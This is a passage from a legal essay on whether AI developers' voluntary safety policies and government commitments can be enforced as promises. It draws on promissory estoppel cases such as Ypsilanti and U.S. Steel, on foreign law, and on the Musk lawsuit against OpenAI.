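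The Michigan Court of Appeals overturned the order the same year, in *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993), because it found no promise. The judges thought a company that asks for a tax break will naturally talk about jobs, since jobs are the purpose of the tax break. The law required applicants to certify that their project was reasonably likely to create or preserve employment. The judges also thought Williams had only expressed a hope, in the exaggerated language that companies use when they want something. The state's supreme court let the decision stand.

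The court's reading of Williams's sentence is fair, because he said the investment would "allow" the plant to keep running, not that GM would keep it running. The broader argument is less comfortable, because it implies that assurances count for less as companies offer them more routinely to get public money.

The township's bigger difficulty was that speakers at the same hearing had told it GM was promising nothing. Dillard Craiger, who chaired the county commission, complained that the company wouldn't say how long it would stay and "might move tomorrow or two years from now". A man named Smith, who had worked for eighteen years, hoped GM would stay another twelve so that he could retire, "but they are not promising anything". The township supervisor replied only to correct Smith about which tax the abatement covered. No board member disagreed with either man, and the board attached no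 condition to its approval. The Michigan Court of Appeals therefore held that relying on a promise would have been unreasonable even if GM had made one.

A legislature that hears from an AI developer is often in the township's position. Someone from the company describes its safety policy, critics reply that the policy is voluntary, and the legislators drop or soften a bill anyway. In a later lawsuit, the critics' testimony would be strong evidence for the developer, because it would show that the legislators had been told the policy was voluntary.

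The township could have protected itself by writing a condition into its resolution. Many governments now put repayment terms, called clawbacks, into their tax deals. A county that gives an AI developer a $10 million tax break for a data center could require the developer to repay the money if it releases a model without an agreed outside test. The county would then have a contract and a definite sum to claim, and wouldn't need to argue about what someone meant at a hearing.

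### U.S. Steel and the mills that had to make a profit

The Michigan judges cited an earlier case from Youngstown, Ohio, where U.S. Steel employed 3,500 workers at two old mills. In September 1977, amid rumors of closure, the local superintendent told employees over a telephone hotline that the mills' survival was "absolutely dependent upon their being profit-makers" and asked for everyone's help.

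The workers' unions accepted combined jobs, less popular shifts and a change in how the company rotated layoffs. In April 1978 management announced the first monthly profit in a long time. A company spokesman reminded the press that management had repeatedly said the mills would stay open if they became profitable, and added, "Well, now they are profitable." In June 1979 the chairman, David Roderick, said on television that the company had no plans to close the mills.

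Workers made decisions based on these statements. After hearing Roderick, Michael Meser chose a college for his son that charged $2,000 a year over one where tuition would have been free. Frank Georges bought a house on November 27, 1979, and heard on the car radio while driving home from the bank that the mills would close.

The workers, the local congressman and Ohio's attorney general sued. Lynd (2015), one of the workers' lawyers, recalls in *Remembering Local 1330* that promissory estoppel was their central claim. According to the Northern District of Ohio's *United Steel Workers, Etc. v. US Steel Corp* (1980), the trial judge ordered the company not to close the mills while the case was pending, then heard five days of evidence. He ruled against the workers on three grounds: nobody had definitely promised to keep the mills open if they became profitable, the statements came from employees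 and public relations staff rather than company officers, and the mills had not become profitable.

Chief Judge Edwards (1980), in *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation*, called the appeal "a cry for help" but upheld that decision on the third ground. The two sides agreed on the figures but disagreed about what "profit" meant. The workers subtracted only the direct costs of making steel from revenue, which gave a margin of about $32.6 million for 1979 and a projected $32.4 million for 1980. The company also subtracted depreciation, selling costs, administration and taxes, which gave a projected loss of about $9.4 million for the mills in 1980.

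The workers pointed out that local managers had used the looser measure both to set the target and to announce that the workforce had met it. Edwards replied that a promise to keep the mills open had to be read in light of normal corporate accounting. That seems hard on workers whose managers set them a target and then congratulated them on meeting it. The result depended partly on the promise being oral. The trial judge wrote that if "profit" had appeared in a written contract, he might have had to choose between the definitions. He instead accepted the company's definition because it was reasonable and nobody had shown bad faith.

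The word "adequate" in a safety policy could cause the same trouble. A developer might tell officials that it will release a model only if its safeguards are adequate, explain in meetings that this means blocking 99 percent of dangerous requests, and later release the model with safeguards that block 95 percent because its committee uses a broader test. Under Edwards's approach, the developer would probably win unless the 99 percent figure appeared in something it had signed. The trial judge's point about who was speaking is less of a problem for claimants here, because a board or chief executive usually backs a safety policy.

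The workers also added a claim to their complaint that decades of dependence on steel had given the community a kind of property right, so U.S. Steel couldn't simply leave the valley in ruins. The trial judge had raised that possibility at a pretrial hearing, but later concluded that no law recognized such a right. Edwards, though evidently sympathetic to the workers, agreed and wrote that policy on plant closings was for Congress and the state legislatures. A judge asked to keep a dangerous AI model off the market could easily leave the decision to legislators too.

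### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments on AI safety from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments, including attacking models before release to find their flaws, sharing information about dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. The first seven companies limited their commitments to models more powerful overall than any then on the market.

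The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, were closer to the promises in today's safety policies. The companies pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

These texts would be hard to enforce as promises for several reasons. The White House companies stated that they *intended* to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and both sets of commitments are expressly voluntary. The word "voluntary" doesn't always rule out a promise, as *Hamer v. Sidway* shows. But it is stronger evidence against one when a company is talking to a government, because the obvious alternative is a legal duty, and a government that accepts a voluntary commitment knows it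 has not imposed one. The White House said it would "remind these companies of their responsibilities", which suggests it did not believe it had a contract.

The companies have kept calling their commitments voluntary. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits. It had presented its first safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, as another way of meeting what it had agreed with the White House. A claimant could use that description to argue that the policy was part of a deal with the government, but would then have to show that there had been a deal.

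The promisee's identity is also unclear. If the companies promised the White House anything, the promisee was presumably the United States, and only the federal government could sue. Members of the public can rarely sue over a company's contract with the government unless the contract allows it. President Trump has since rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, although nobody has formally withdrawn the companies' commitments.

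The Seoul commitments involved two host governments and companies from several countries, but did not specify whose law would apply. In England, a government that relied on them could not sue on promissory estoppel, because English courts have held since *Combe v Combe* (1951) that the doctrine works only as a defense. According to METR's index, six of the signatories have never published a framework. This is about as clear a breach as anyone could find in this field, because the companies had committed to publishing one by a set deadline, yet it has had no legal consequences.

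### Can holding back regulation count as reliance?

A government's best argument is that it gave something up because of a company's promise. Dropping a bill for that reason would be forbearance under section 90.

The facts of 2023 don't fit this argument well. Three months after the first White House commitments, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. The commitments were to last only until regulation took effect, so the companies had no reason to think they would be spared regulation in return.

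Causation would be hard to prove even on better facts. A president doesn't control Congress, and legislators may have many different reasons for not passing a bill. To prove that the pledge made the difference, a government would need a majority of both chambers to give something like Michael Meser's account of choosing a college. The loss is also hard to measure. Ypsilanti could add up the taxes it had waived, but a legislature that waited two years can still pass its law and can't put a price on the delay.

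A government can't easily use a promise not to regulate as consideration for a contract. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), a lottery company had paid the state for a 25-year charter, and the state then banned lotteries. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban because a legislature can't bargain away its power to protect the public. Since Congress could not bind itself to leave AI developers alone, it has little to offer them in exchange for a safety promise.

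A claim would be more plausible if one official had the power to act, was about to use it, and stopped because of a written assurance. For example, if an agency had drafted an order against a developer's model and withdrew it after the developer promised in writing to run an outside test, the agency could show what it gave up and why.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026 succeeded these commitments. Anthropic reports that companies pledged in the Accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledged action is specific, but a developer could plausibly satisfy it with a narrow agreement. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord, without mentioning Altman's more ambitious pledge.

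### How well the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. They then searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

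The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

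The scores are better evidence of what an outsider can check than of what the companies did. A zero means that a company had published no adequate evidence, not necessarily that it broke its word, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A developer might guard its weights very well and prefer not to explain how. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security hardly develop models at all.

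Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, because the commitments didn't provide any. One commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a team has been empowered. A judge would have the same problem under the Restatement's rule on vague promises, but is supposed to apply the test the parties agreed on, not invent one as the researchers did.

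### OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it is based. It had started as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Both attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. After long negotiations, Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection with conditions, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

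Under these terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards, including halting the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

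| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Attorneys general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Public list of voluntary commitments | Public list of voluntary commitments | Signed memorandum in California; conditions in a formal statement in Delaware |
| Who received them | The Biden administration, perhaps the public | Two host governments, perhaps the public | Two named officials |
| What the government gave | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | It did not oppose the restructuring |
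| A definite term | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | A published framework by February 2025 | A committee with power to halt a release |
| Means of enforcement | None | None | Court action by the attorneys general |

Unlike the White House, Jennings and Bonta had a specific legal objection that they could raise or drop. Giving up a plausible legal claim is good consideration, which is why settlements bind the people who sign them. They may not need contract law, because they can also use their powers over charities without proving reliance. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the terms were only aspirational, because it accepted them to get its restructuring through.

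The undertakings mainly settle who decides and what they must consider. The committee has the power to halt a dangerous model but isn't required to use it. If the committee honestly concluded that a release was safe, an attorney general who disagreed would have trouble showing a breach. A breach would be much easier to show if OpenAI's directors had overruled the committee, or had weighed lost revenue in deciding a safety question.

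Only the two attorneys general can enforce these terms directly. Both are elected officials with many other cases, although California has been willing to sue OpenAI over other matters. An engineer or a customer has no right to enforce the terms, just as Smith had no right to enforce Ypsilanti's tax deal. The committee may soon know more than any of them, because Transluce will give it the full findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version.

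## How often these claims succeed and why courts hold back

An engineer, customer or researcher who thinks a developer has broken its safety policy lacks an attorney general's powers and would usually have to sue for breach of contract or under promissory estoppel. No study covers such claims against AI developers. Legal scholars have been counting promissory estoppel decisions in other kinds of cases since the 1980s, but they have reached very different conclusions about a claimant's chances of winning.

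### Four decades of counting

Early counts of court decisions were encouraging for plaintiffs. In *Beyond Promissory Estoppel* (1985), Daniel Farber and John Matheson surveyed more than two hundred decisions from the previous ten years and found courts enforcing commercial promises with little proof that anyone had relied on them. They proposed making this practice a rule, so that a promise made to further a company's business would bind the company even if no one relied on it. Their rule would help someone suing over a safety policy, because few readers can show that they relied on one.

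Later counts found lower success rates. In *Drafting Chapter 2 of the ALI's Employment Law Restatement*, Hillman (2015) recalls that his 1998 study of American decisions showed "a very low success rate" for promissory estoppel. No single subject or type of dispute accounted for the low rate. He also studied employment cases separately and concluded that workers who bring these claims face "formidable hurdles".

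Pham (1994), in *The Waning of Promissory Estoppel*, gives figures for a slightly earlier period. Pham searched the reported decisions of all state courts from 1981 to 1992 and found only 28 in which a court had granted relief, or a little over two a year for the whole country. For the two states with the most detailed data, Pham used an earlier collection of Hillman's:

| Outcome, 1981–1992 | New York | California |
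|---|---|---|
| The court rejected the claim | 29 | 10 |
| The court let the claim continue toward trial | 3 | 1 |
| The court found the promisor liable, or at least let a jury decide | 2 | 2 |
| All decisions | 34 | 13 |

Claimants established liability or reached a jury in four of the 47 decisions, about 9 percent. A higher court later canceled one of the two California successes on other grounds.

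Pham thought the cases earlier scholars chose had made them too optimistic. Many of those cases came from before 1981, when the second Restatement appeared. Others came from federal courts, whose interpretations of state law don't bind state courts, and some had only let a claim continue without deciding who should win. That last criticism is fair, but a company that fails to get a claim dismissed often pays to settle it, so claimants may value such a ruling more than Pham did.

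Jimenez (2010), in *The Many Faces of Promissory Estoppel*, examined more than three hundred decisions from 1981 to 2008 and concluded that the doctrine was much more important than people had thought. Hillman attributes the far higher success rate Jimenez found mainly to his search method. Jimenez searched for decisions containing the words "as justice requires", and courts may be more inclined to write about justice when the claimant wins, a problem Jimenez acknowledged.

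Judges have little reason to quote the phrase after rejecting a claim, because it comes from the sentence in section 90 about limiting the remedy. Suppose courts decide 100 claims and claimants win 10. If judges quote the phrase in 8 of the 10 wins and 12 of the 90 losses, a search for it will find 20 decisions, and claimants will seem to win 40 percent of the time.

Jimenez's other findings are more useful for judging a claim over a safety policy. Most judges required both a promise and reliance, which weakens the hope that courts will adopt Farber and Matheson's rule. Few required the claimant to prove that justice demanded enforcement, even though Jimenez had selected decisions that used the word "justice". Courts generally awarded successful claimants expectation damages, the more generous measure.

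A low success rate may also reflect weak claims more than unfavorable law. Kostritsky (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of Promissory Estoppel*, surveyed five years of cases and argued that raw ratios of wins to losses mean little without judging how strong each claim was. After allowing for weak claims, Kostritsky found that claimants won a significant share. This is plausible, because lawyers often add promissory estoppel as a fallback to a contract claim. If the contract claim fails because the defendant never promised anything, the fallback fails too and adds to the count of promissory estoppel losses. The weakness of Kostritsky's approach is that a researcher who knows a claim failed may be more likely to judge it weak.

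All these studies rely on published opinions, so they leave out settlements, arbitrations, and most jury verdicts that nobody appealed. A company with a weak case has good reason to settle before a judge writes an opinion, so the studies may understate how often strong claims succeed. But people who are told they will lose often don't sue, which may bias the results the other way.

Published opinions can also leave out important facts. Hillman (2016), in *Precedent in Contract Cases and the Importance(?) of the Whole Story*, praises the contracts scholar William Whitford for work that confirms the limits of judicial opinions. Whitford and Stewart Macaulay reexamined the case of the baker who sold his business to open a Red Owl supermarket. They concluded that the result was just and that scholars would have found it less controversial if they had known all the facts.

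These counts are good reason for a claimant to be pessimistic, but the odds in a particular case can't be calculated from them. The hospital group, with its minutes and its $300,000 bill, has a much stronger claim than most of the people in Pham's table, while a member of the public who merely approved of a safety policy has a weaker claim than most of them.

### What the winners had in common

Pham noticed that courts often upheld promissory estoppel claims where they had found a breach of contract or could have found one. In *Mers v. Dispatch Printing Co.* (1988), an Ohio employer suspended a traveling salesperson after his arrest and promised to reinstate him with back pay if the charges were resolved in his favor. The jury couldn't agree and the prosecution dropped the charges, but the employer fired him. The court ruled for the salesperson on both contract and promissory estoppel, using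 much the same reasoning for each.

In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a Minnesota pharmacist accepted a job offer, quit his old job and turned down another offer, and then learned that the new employer would not hire him because it couldn't get a favorable reference. The court held that there was no contract, since either side could have ended the job at any time, but it allowed a claim for promissory estoppel. Pham thought the court could just as easily have found a contract.

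Each employer had dealt with one person about one job, and had nearly made an ordinary bargain. A safety policy posted on a website is much further from a bargain, so claimants can take little comfort from these successes.

Courts also draw the line between a promise and a reassurance unpredictably, even in cases about a single conversation. In 1995 an Ohio appeals court ruled against an employee who had heard that the job "was secure" and that there was no need to look for other work. The next year another Ohio appeals court ruled for an employee whose employer had told her that "she did not need to look for another job". Hillman thinks most courts are too quick to reject such claims before trial. But if judges disagree about assurances this simple, a developer can reasonably expect some of them to find no promise in a safety policy full of conditions.

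Hillman also found that workers generally had to show that they had turned down a particular offer. Accepting a job, staying in it or not looking for another was not enough, although Hillman points out that staying out of the job market can damage a career. The handbook cases require less of employees, who can accept a handbook's terms by continuing to work. An AI engineer who stayed at a developer because of its safety policy would therefore have a stronger claim in contract, while one who rejected a better-paid job has a reasonable claim under either theory.

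Courts have also held that an employee who receives inconsistent statements can't reasonably rely on the favorable one. A developer that writes "we will" on one page and calls its policy voluntary on another has made similarly inconsistent statements.

### A promise to everyone, with nothing asked in return

A developer addresses its safety policy to the public, so a judge may wonder why one reader should be able to enforce it. The factory workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* had a similar problem because Wal-Mart had addressed its code to suppliers.

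In *Enforcing Corporate Social Responsibility Codes* (2015), a comparison of English and German law, Anna Beckers argues that private law should take companies' public codes seriously as self-imposed obligations. A company addresses the public to win its trust, so the size of the audience is an odd reason to release the company from its word. Courts also have practical ways to decide who may sue. In the smoke ball case, the judges allowed claims from people who had used the ball as directed, and section 90 allows claims from people who foreseeably relied on a promise.

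This is a good answer for a customer or an employee who did something because of the policy, but it doesn't help people who never heard of the policy and whom a dangerous model might injure. Kishanthi Parella has argued, in work on supply chains, that contract law should do more to protect outsiders put at risk by companies' contracts. Her argument could help if a developer had promised safety tests in a contract with a cloud provider and then skipped them. It is harder to apply to a policy that the developer only published, because there may be no contract.

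An older objection is that the promisor got nothing in exchange for the promise. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, wrote in 1884 that it "would cut up the doctrine of consideration by the roots" if people could make such a promise binding by acting on it. In 1933 the federal judge Learned Hand gave a more practical reason in a case about a withdrawn bid. He wrote that it doesn't promote justice to help "those who do not protect themselves" (quoted in Snyder 2009, *Hunting Promissory Estoppel*), and he thought businesses could protect themselves by making a contract.

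California's highest court took the opposite view in the paving case, *Drennan*. Hand's point still has some force against a bank that could have negotiated for a binding safety clause and didn't, but little against someone with a $20 subscription, who can't negotiate anything.

*Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959), which Verkerke reprints, is a good example of a promise worth enforcing even though the company got nothing in return. Anna Feinberg had worked for a drug manufacturer in St. Louis for 37 years when its board resolved in 1947 to pay her $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. She admitted that she would have kept working there without the resolution, so her continued work was not given in exchange for the pension. She retired in 1949. Seven years later a new president, on the advice of the company's accountants and lawyer, sent her $100 instead. The Missouri court enforced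 the promise because she had relied on it when she gave up a well-paid job she could have kept.

AI developers arguably get more from their safety policies than Pfeiffer got from its resolution, because a good reputation helps them attract staff and customers. But Pfeiffer's board named one person and an exact sum, and sent two directors to her apartment to tell her. A judge who sympathized with Feinberg could still see a safety policy as a statement of how a company intends to run its business.

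### Liability without limit, and judges as safety engineers

Courts also worry about how many people might sue, a concern Metzger and Phillips raised about claims by third parties. Suppose a developer with 100 million paying users skips a test it had promised. If every user could claim back one month's fee of $20, the developer would owe $2 billion for skipping a test that might have cost $200,000.

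The requirement of reliance greatly reduces that sum. If 40 business customers had received the policy from a salesperson, chosen the developer because of it and spent $300,000 each, they could claim $12 million between them, a serious but not ruinous sum for a large developer. Section 90 also lets a judge award less than the full value of the promise. Claimants can't rely much on this limit, because Jimenez found that judges usually award full expectation damages, and a developer could fairly reply that it offers little protection.

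Another objection is that judges know little about AI. To decide whether a developer's safeguards were "adequate", a judge would have to choose between experts who disagree about how to measure the risk. The judge might approve a dangerous release, or punish a developer for a sensible decision that turned out badly.

Judges regularly decide technical questions with the help of expert witnesses, though, such as whether a surgeon was careless, whether a bridge met its specifications or whether one drug infringes the patent on another. Many clauses in safety policies, such as Anthropic's deadlines for risk reports, don't need an expert. For clauses that depend on the developer's own judgment, a court can ask whether the developer made that judgment honestly, as the California Supreme Court did with the shopping-center leases in *Mattei*.

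The complexity of AI is therefore a strong objection to enforcing a promise of adequate safeguards, but a weak one to enforcing a promise to run a named test by a given date. Dismissing both claims on that ground would be too lenient on developers.

### Would enforcement make companies promise less?

The legal philosopher Morris Cohen argued in 1933 that business people need some freedom to change their minds. If every chance promise bound them, he wrote, "negotiations would be checked by such fear". Fear of being bound could similarly discourage AI developers from publishing safety policies. A company's lawyers might replace "we will test" with "we aim to test", or advise the company to publish nothing that the law doesn't require.

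After courts began to enforce employee handbooks, many employers kept them but added disclaimers. Staff could still read the rules but had less chance of enforcing them.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky explains why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. He says he worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and hoped it would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give regulators practices to copy, and help people agree about the risks. None of these aims needed ironclad commitments. He expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards, but he didn't expect people to treat the policies as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise.

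Karnofsky says the old policy worked well when the goal was ambitious but achievable. For example, Anthropic wanted its models to resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. This required cooperation from many departments, some of which had other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something very like the policy.

At the next level, however, people generally understood the policy to require protecting the model weights against attackers backed by foreign governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic, and he didn't think Anthropic should do that while its rivals carried on.

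Karnofsky also says that when Anthropic tested its models, staff knew that finding one to be over the line could badly damage the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it wasn't. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This is evidence for judicial restraint. A company loosened its commitments partly because people had come to see them as rigid. The pressure on testing is especially worrying because a legal penalty could add to it. If a developer had to pay damages whenever it released a model it had found to be dangerous, it would have a reason to look less hard for danger.

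But Karnofsky's account doesn't prove that lawsuits would have the same effect. The pressures he describes came from the policy's requirements and the people who took them seriously, not from any court. A lawsuit by a few customers who had relied on the policy might cost a developer some millions of dollars, a much smaller threat than having to stop training new models. Karnofsky had also been pressing for the revision for about a year, partly because he thinks a commitment to pause alone was never a good idea. And he was speaking only for himself, about a single company.

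In the same revision, Anthropic also committed to regular risk reports, which are easier for an outsider to check than a pause would have been. If developers replace a few sweeping promises with several precise ones because they fear being held to their word, the public may not lose much. Karnofsky expected that a company with little interest in safety would abandon a promise to pause as soon as it became burdensome, so such a promise may have been worth little to begin with.

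Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any leading developer would unilaterally pause or greatly slow its work because of a policy like this. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although its policy no longer contained a general promise to do so. The pause doesn't refute Karnofsky, because the policy didn't cause it, but it suggests that the wording of a company's commitments is only a rough guide to how careful the company will be.

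The risk that developers will promise less is therefore a good reason to be cautious about enforcing sweeping, long-term promises, especially those that penalize a developer for reporting bad news. That risk does little to excuse a developer that promised a specific test, took a customer's money and secretly skipped the test. A developer can avoid that kind of liability by running the test or telling the customer that it won't.

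### Scotland: a promise that nobody has to accept

American courts are reluctant to enforce promises made for nothing in return, but this is a choice that some other legal systems have not made. In Scotland, a promise can bind the person who makes it even if nobody accepts it, pays for it or relies on it.

Snyder traces this rule to Viscount Stair, a seventeenth-century Scottish judge who wrote the country's most influential legal treatise. Stair held that a promise can bind before the other side accepts it, which the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had denied. But he distinguished between desire, resolution and engagement, and held that only an engagement creates an obligation. A statement of what someone had resolved to do was not binding, even in writing.

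An AI developer that says "we would like to hold back dangerous models" expresses a desire, and one that says "we have decided to hold back dangerous models" reports a resolution. "We undertake to hold back dangerous models" sounds like an engagement. Stair's definition of an engagement is somewhat circular, as Snyder notes, because it amounts to an act of will that gives someone else the power to demand performance. A Scottish judge would have to decide whether the developer meant to give anyone that power.

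Stair made an exception that could help claimants, under which a resolution may bind if the speaker holds it out "to assure others". OpenAI writes that it wants the public to be able to trust that it follows its policy, which looks a lot like assuring others.

The smoke ball case would have been much easier in Scotland. The twentieth-century Scottish scholar T. B. Smith showed that a court there could treat the company's advertisement as a binding promise without finding acceptance or consideration. Smith was partly trying to preserve the Scottish rule, because judges had begun to force promises of rewards and options into the English pattern of offer and acceptance. The *Principles of European Contract Law*, a model code by European scholars, later included a similar rule, but only for promises that the speaker intends to be legally binding.

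Proof used to be an obstacle because Stair required written evidence of a promise. A published policy would rarely have trouble meeting that requirement, and a 1995 statute now exempts promises made in the course of business from having to be in writing.

A claim to enforce an AI safety policy would probably fare better in Scotland than in California. The claimant wouldn't need to find a request in the policy or prove that they had relied on it, which is where most American claims would fail. In principle, Scottish courts also treat an order to perform as an ordinary remedy, which could help someone who has lost no money. But the developer would argue that a "voluntary framework" it can amend at any time shows no intention to give strangers a legal right, and for many clauses that argument would probably succeed.

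### Germany: the finder who never saw the poster

Under section 657 of the German Civil Code, someone who publicly announces a reward for an act must pay whoever performs it, even if that person wasn't acting because of the announcement. Someone who finds a lost dog can therefore claim the reward without having seen the poster, which New York law traditionally doesn't allow.

The person who offered the reward can withdraw it until someone has performed the act, either by announcing the withdrawal in the same way as the reward or by telling people individually. Section 45 of the Restatement is more generous, because it protects people who have started the act but not finished it.

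The rule would help a security researcher who found a flaw in an AI model and reported it before learning that the developer offered $25,000 for such reports. It would hardly help anyone suing over a safety policy, because the developer hasn't announced a reward for any act. German law generally requires a contract before one person owes another a performance, with a few exceptions like this one.

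A business customer might also be able to use *culpa in contrahendo*, or fault in contracting. Snyder describes this mainly German doctrine, which gives a remedy against someone whose fault during negotiations harms the other side. If a developer's salesperson carelessly told the hospital group that outside experts tested every version, the group could try to recover its wasted $300,000 under the doctrine. The claim would rest on what the developer said in the negotiations, so the published policy would matter mainly as part of the sales talk.

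### What a trader tells a consumer in Britain

Many American customers lose because they can't show that a business's statement was part of their contract. Under section 50 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, anything a business says or writes to a consumer about itself or a service it supplies becomes a term of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy or when making a later decision about the service. The consumer doesn't have to show that the business meant the statement to be part of the deal, and the business can't use its standard terms to escape the rule.

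Suppose a chatbot company in London shows new subscribers the sentence "Independent experts test every model before you use it". Because of that sentence, a woman pays £20 a month for the chatbot instead of £15 for another one. The company then switches her to an untested model. In California she would have to overcome an entire-agreement clause, but in Britain the sentence is probably a term of her contract, and she could ask for part of her money back. If the court thought an untested chatbot was worth £5 a month less, she would get £5 for each month she used the untested model.

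The rule has limits that matter for safety policies. The business must have said or written the statement *to the consumer*, so a policy elsewhere on its website may not count. The consumer must have taken the statement into account, which excludes nearly everyone who never read it. Any qualification the business gave on the same occasion also counts, so "we may change this policy" would weaken the promise. Businesses such as the hospital group can't use section 50, because it protects only individuals acting mainly outside their work.

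A developer might also argue that a chatbot is digital content rather than a service. Digital content has its own part of the Act, which requires it to match its description. A statement about testing could therefore still help the buyer, but the developer would have more room to dispute which statements count.

A safety policy would be easier to enforce under section 50 than under American contract law if the developer showed its customers a specific sentence from it. But the usual remedy is modest, and individual subscribers are unlikely to sue over £5 a month.

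### England and Australia: can a claimant sue on an estoppel?

Outside consumer law, a person who relied on a promise without giving anything in return is in a weaker position in England than in the United States. The modern English doctrine of promissory estoppel began in 1947 with a case about a London landlord who had halved the rent on a block of flats during the war. Lord Denning, then a trial judge, said the tenant could use the landlord's promise as a defense against a later claim for the other half.

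Four years later, in *Combe v Combe*, a divorced woman sued her former husband, who had promised to pay her £100 a year and never paid anything. She argued that she hadn't applied to a court for maintenance because of his promise. Denning, by then on the Court of Appeal, ruled against her. The husband hadn't asked her not to apply, so she had given no consideration, and an estoppel could not create a new right to sue. English lawyers still describe this limit by calling promissory estoppel a shield and not a sword.

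Snyder suggests that England may have less need of the American rule, because English courts are arguably less strict about consideration. They also allow claims based on reliance when the promise concerns land. An AI safety policy does not concern land, so someone who relied on one in England would have to find a contract, as the customers did in the travel agents' case. The hospital group would lose the fallback it has in California. A researcher could still use promissory estoppel as a defense if a developer promised not to sue over good-faith testing and then sued.

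Australia's highest court went further in *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988). Waltons, a retailer, was negotiating to lease a building that the Mahers would build on their land in New South Wales. Its lawyers indicated they expected the company to approve the deal. The Mahers signed their part of the lease and sent it over, then demolished an old building and started on the new one, because Waltons wanted it soon. Waltons meanwhile had second thoughts and told its lawyers to go slow. It learned the demolition was under way but didn't warn the Mahers. When the new building was about 40 percent complete, Waltons said it would not go ahead.

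The High Court of Australia held Waltons liable even though the two sides had never exchanged a finished contract. The court found it unconscionable for the company to keep quiet while the Mahers spent money believing that a lease was certain to follow. English courts have since cited the decision, and some commentators expect English law to move in the same direction.

A claim over a safety policy would be more likely to succeed in Australia than in England, but probably no more likely than in California. In *Waltons* the judges emphasized that the Mahers expected a particular legal relationship and that Waltons knew it. A reader of a developer's website seldom expects any legal relationship with the developer, and the developer doesn't know the reader exists.

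The hospital group could come much closer. Suppose the developer's staff spent three months helping the group connect the model to its records system, knew that the group would use only software that outside experts had tested, and decided in the second month to skip the test. If they said nothing while the group kept spending, the developer would be in much the same position as Waltons, which stayed silent when it knew the old building was being demolished.

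## Lawsuits against AI developers and the laws that now require compliance

The hospital group is hypothetical, and no court has yet ruled on a real claim that an AI developer broke a promise by departing from its safety policy. Elon Musk's litigation against OpenAI came closest, but it ended after more than two years without a decision on his original claims for breach of contract and promissory estoppel. State attorneys general and campaign groups have since sued developers over safety on other grounds, and three states have passed laws about developers' published safety frameworks.

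### Musk's "Founding Agreement"

Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board three years later. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI and his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court. According to Musk, they had made a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would develop human-level AI as a nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity, and publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. He argued that OpenAI had broken this agreement by keeping its GPT-4 model secret and letting Microsoft profit from it.

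No document had that title. Musk pieced the agreement together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and some emails, including a 2015 exchange in which Altman set out a plan for the new lab and Musk replied "Agree on all". His promissory estoppel claim rested on the money and time he had given because of what the others told him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the allegations fictitious and contrived, and the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

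Musk's facts were in some ways much better than those of someone suing over a safety policy, because he had dealt with the founders personally and had given them money they wanted. But the wording he relied on, "the benefit of humanity", is at least as vague as "adequate safeguards".

The state court never ruled on any of this, because Musk withdrew the lawsuit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He filed a new one in federal court on August 5. LawInc's *Musk vs. Altman* (2024) lists fraud, breach of contract and unfair competition among its many claims. Musk now put promissory fraud first, which means making a promise without intending to keep it, and breach of contract sixth.

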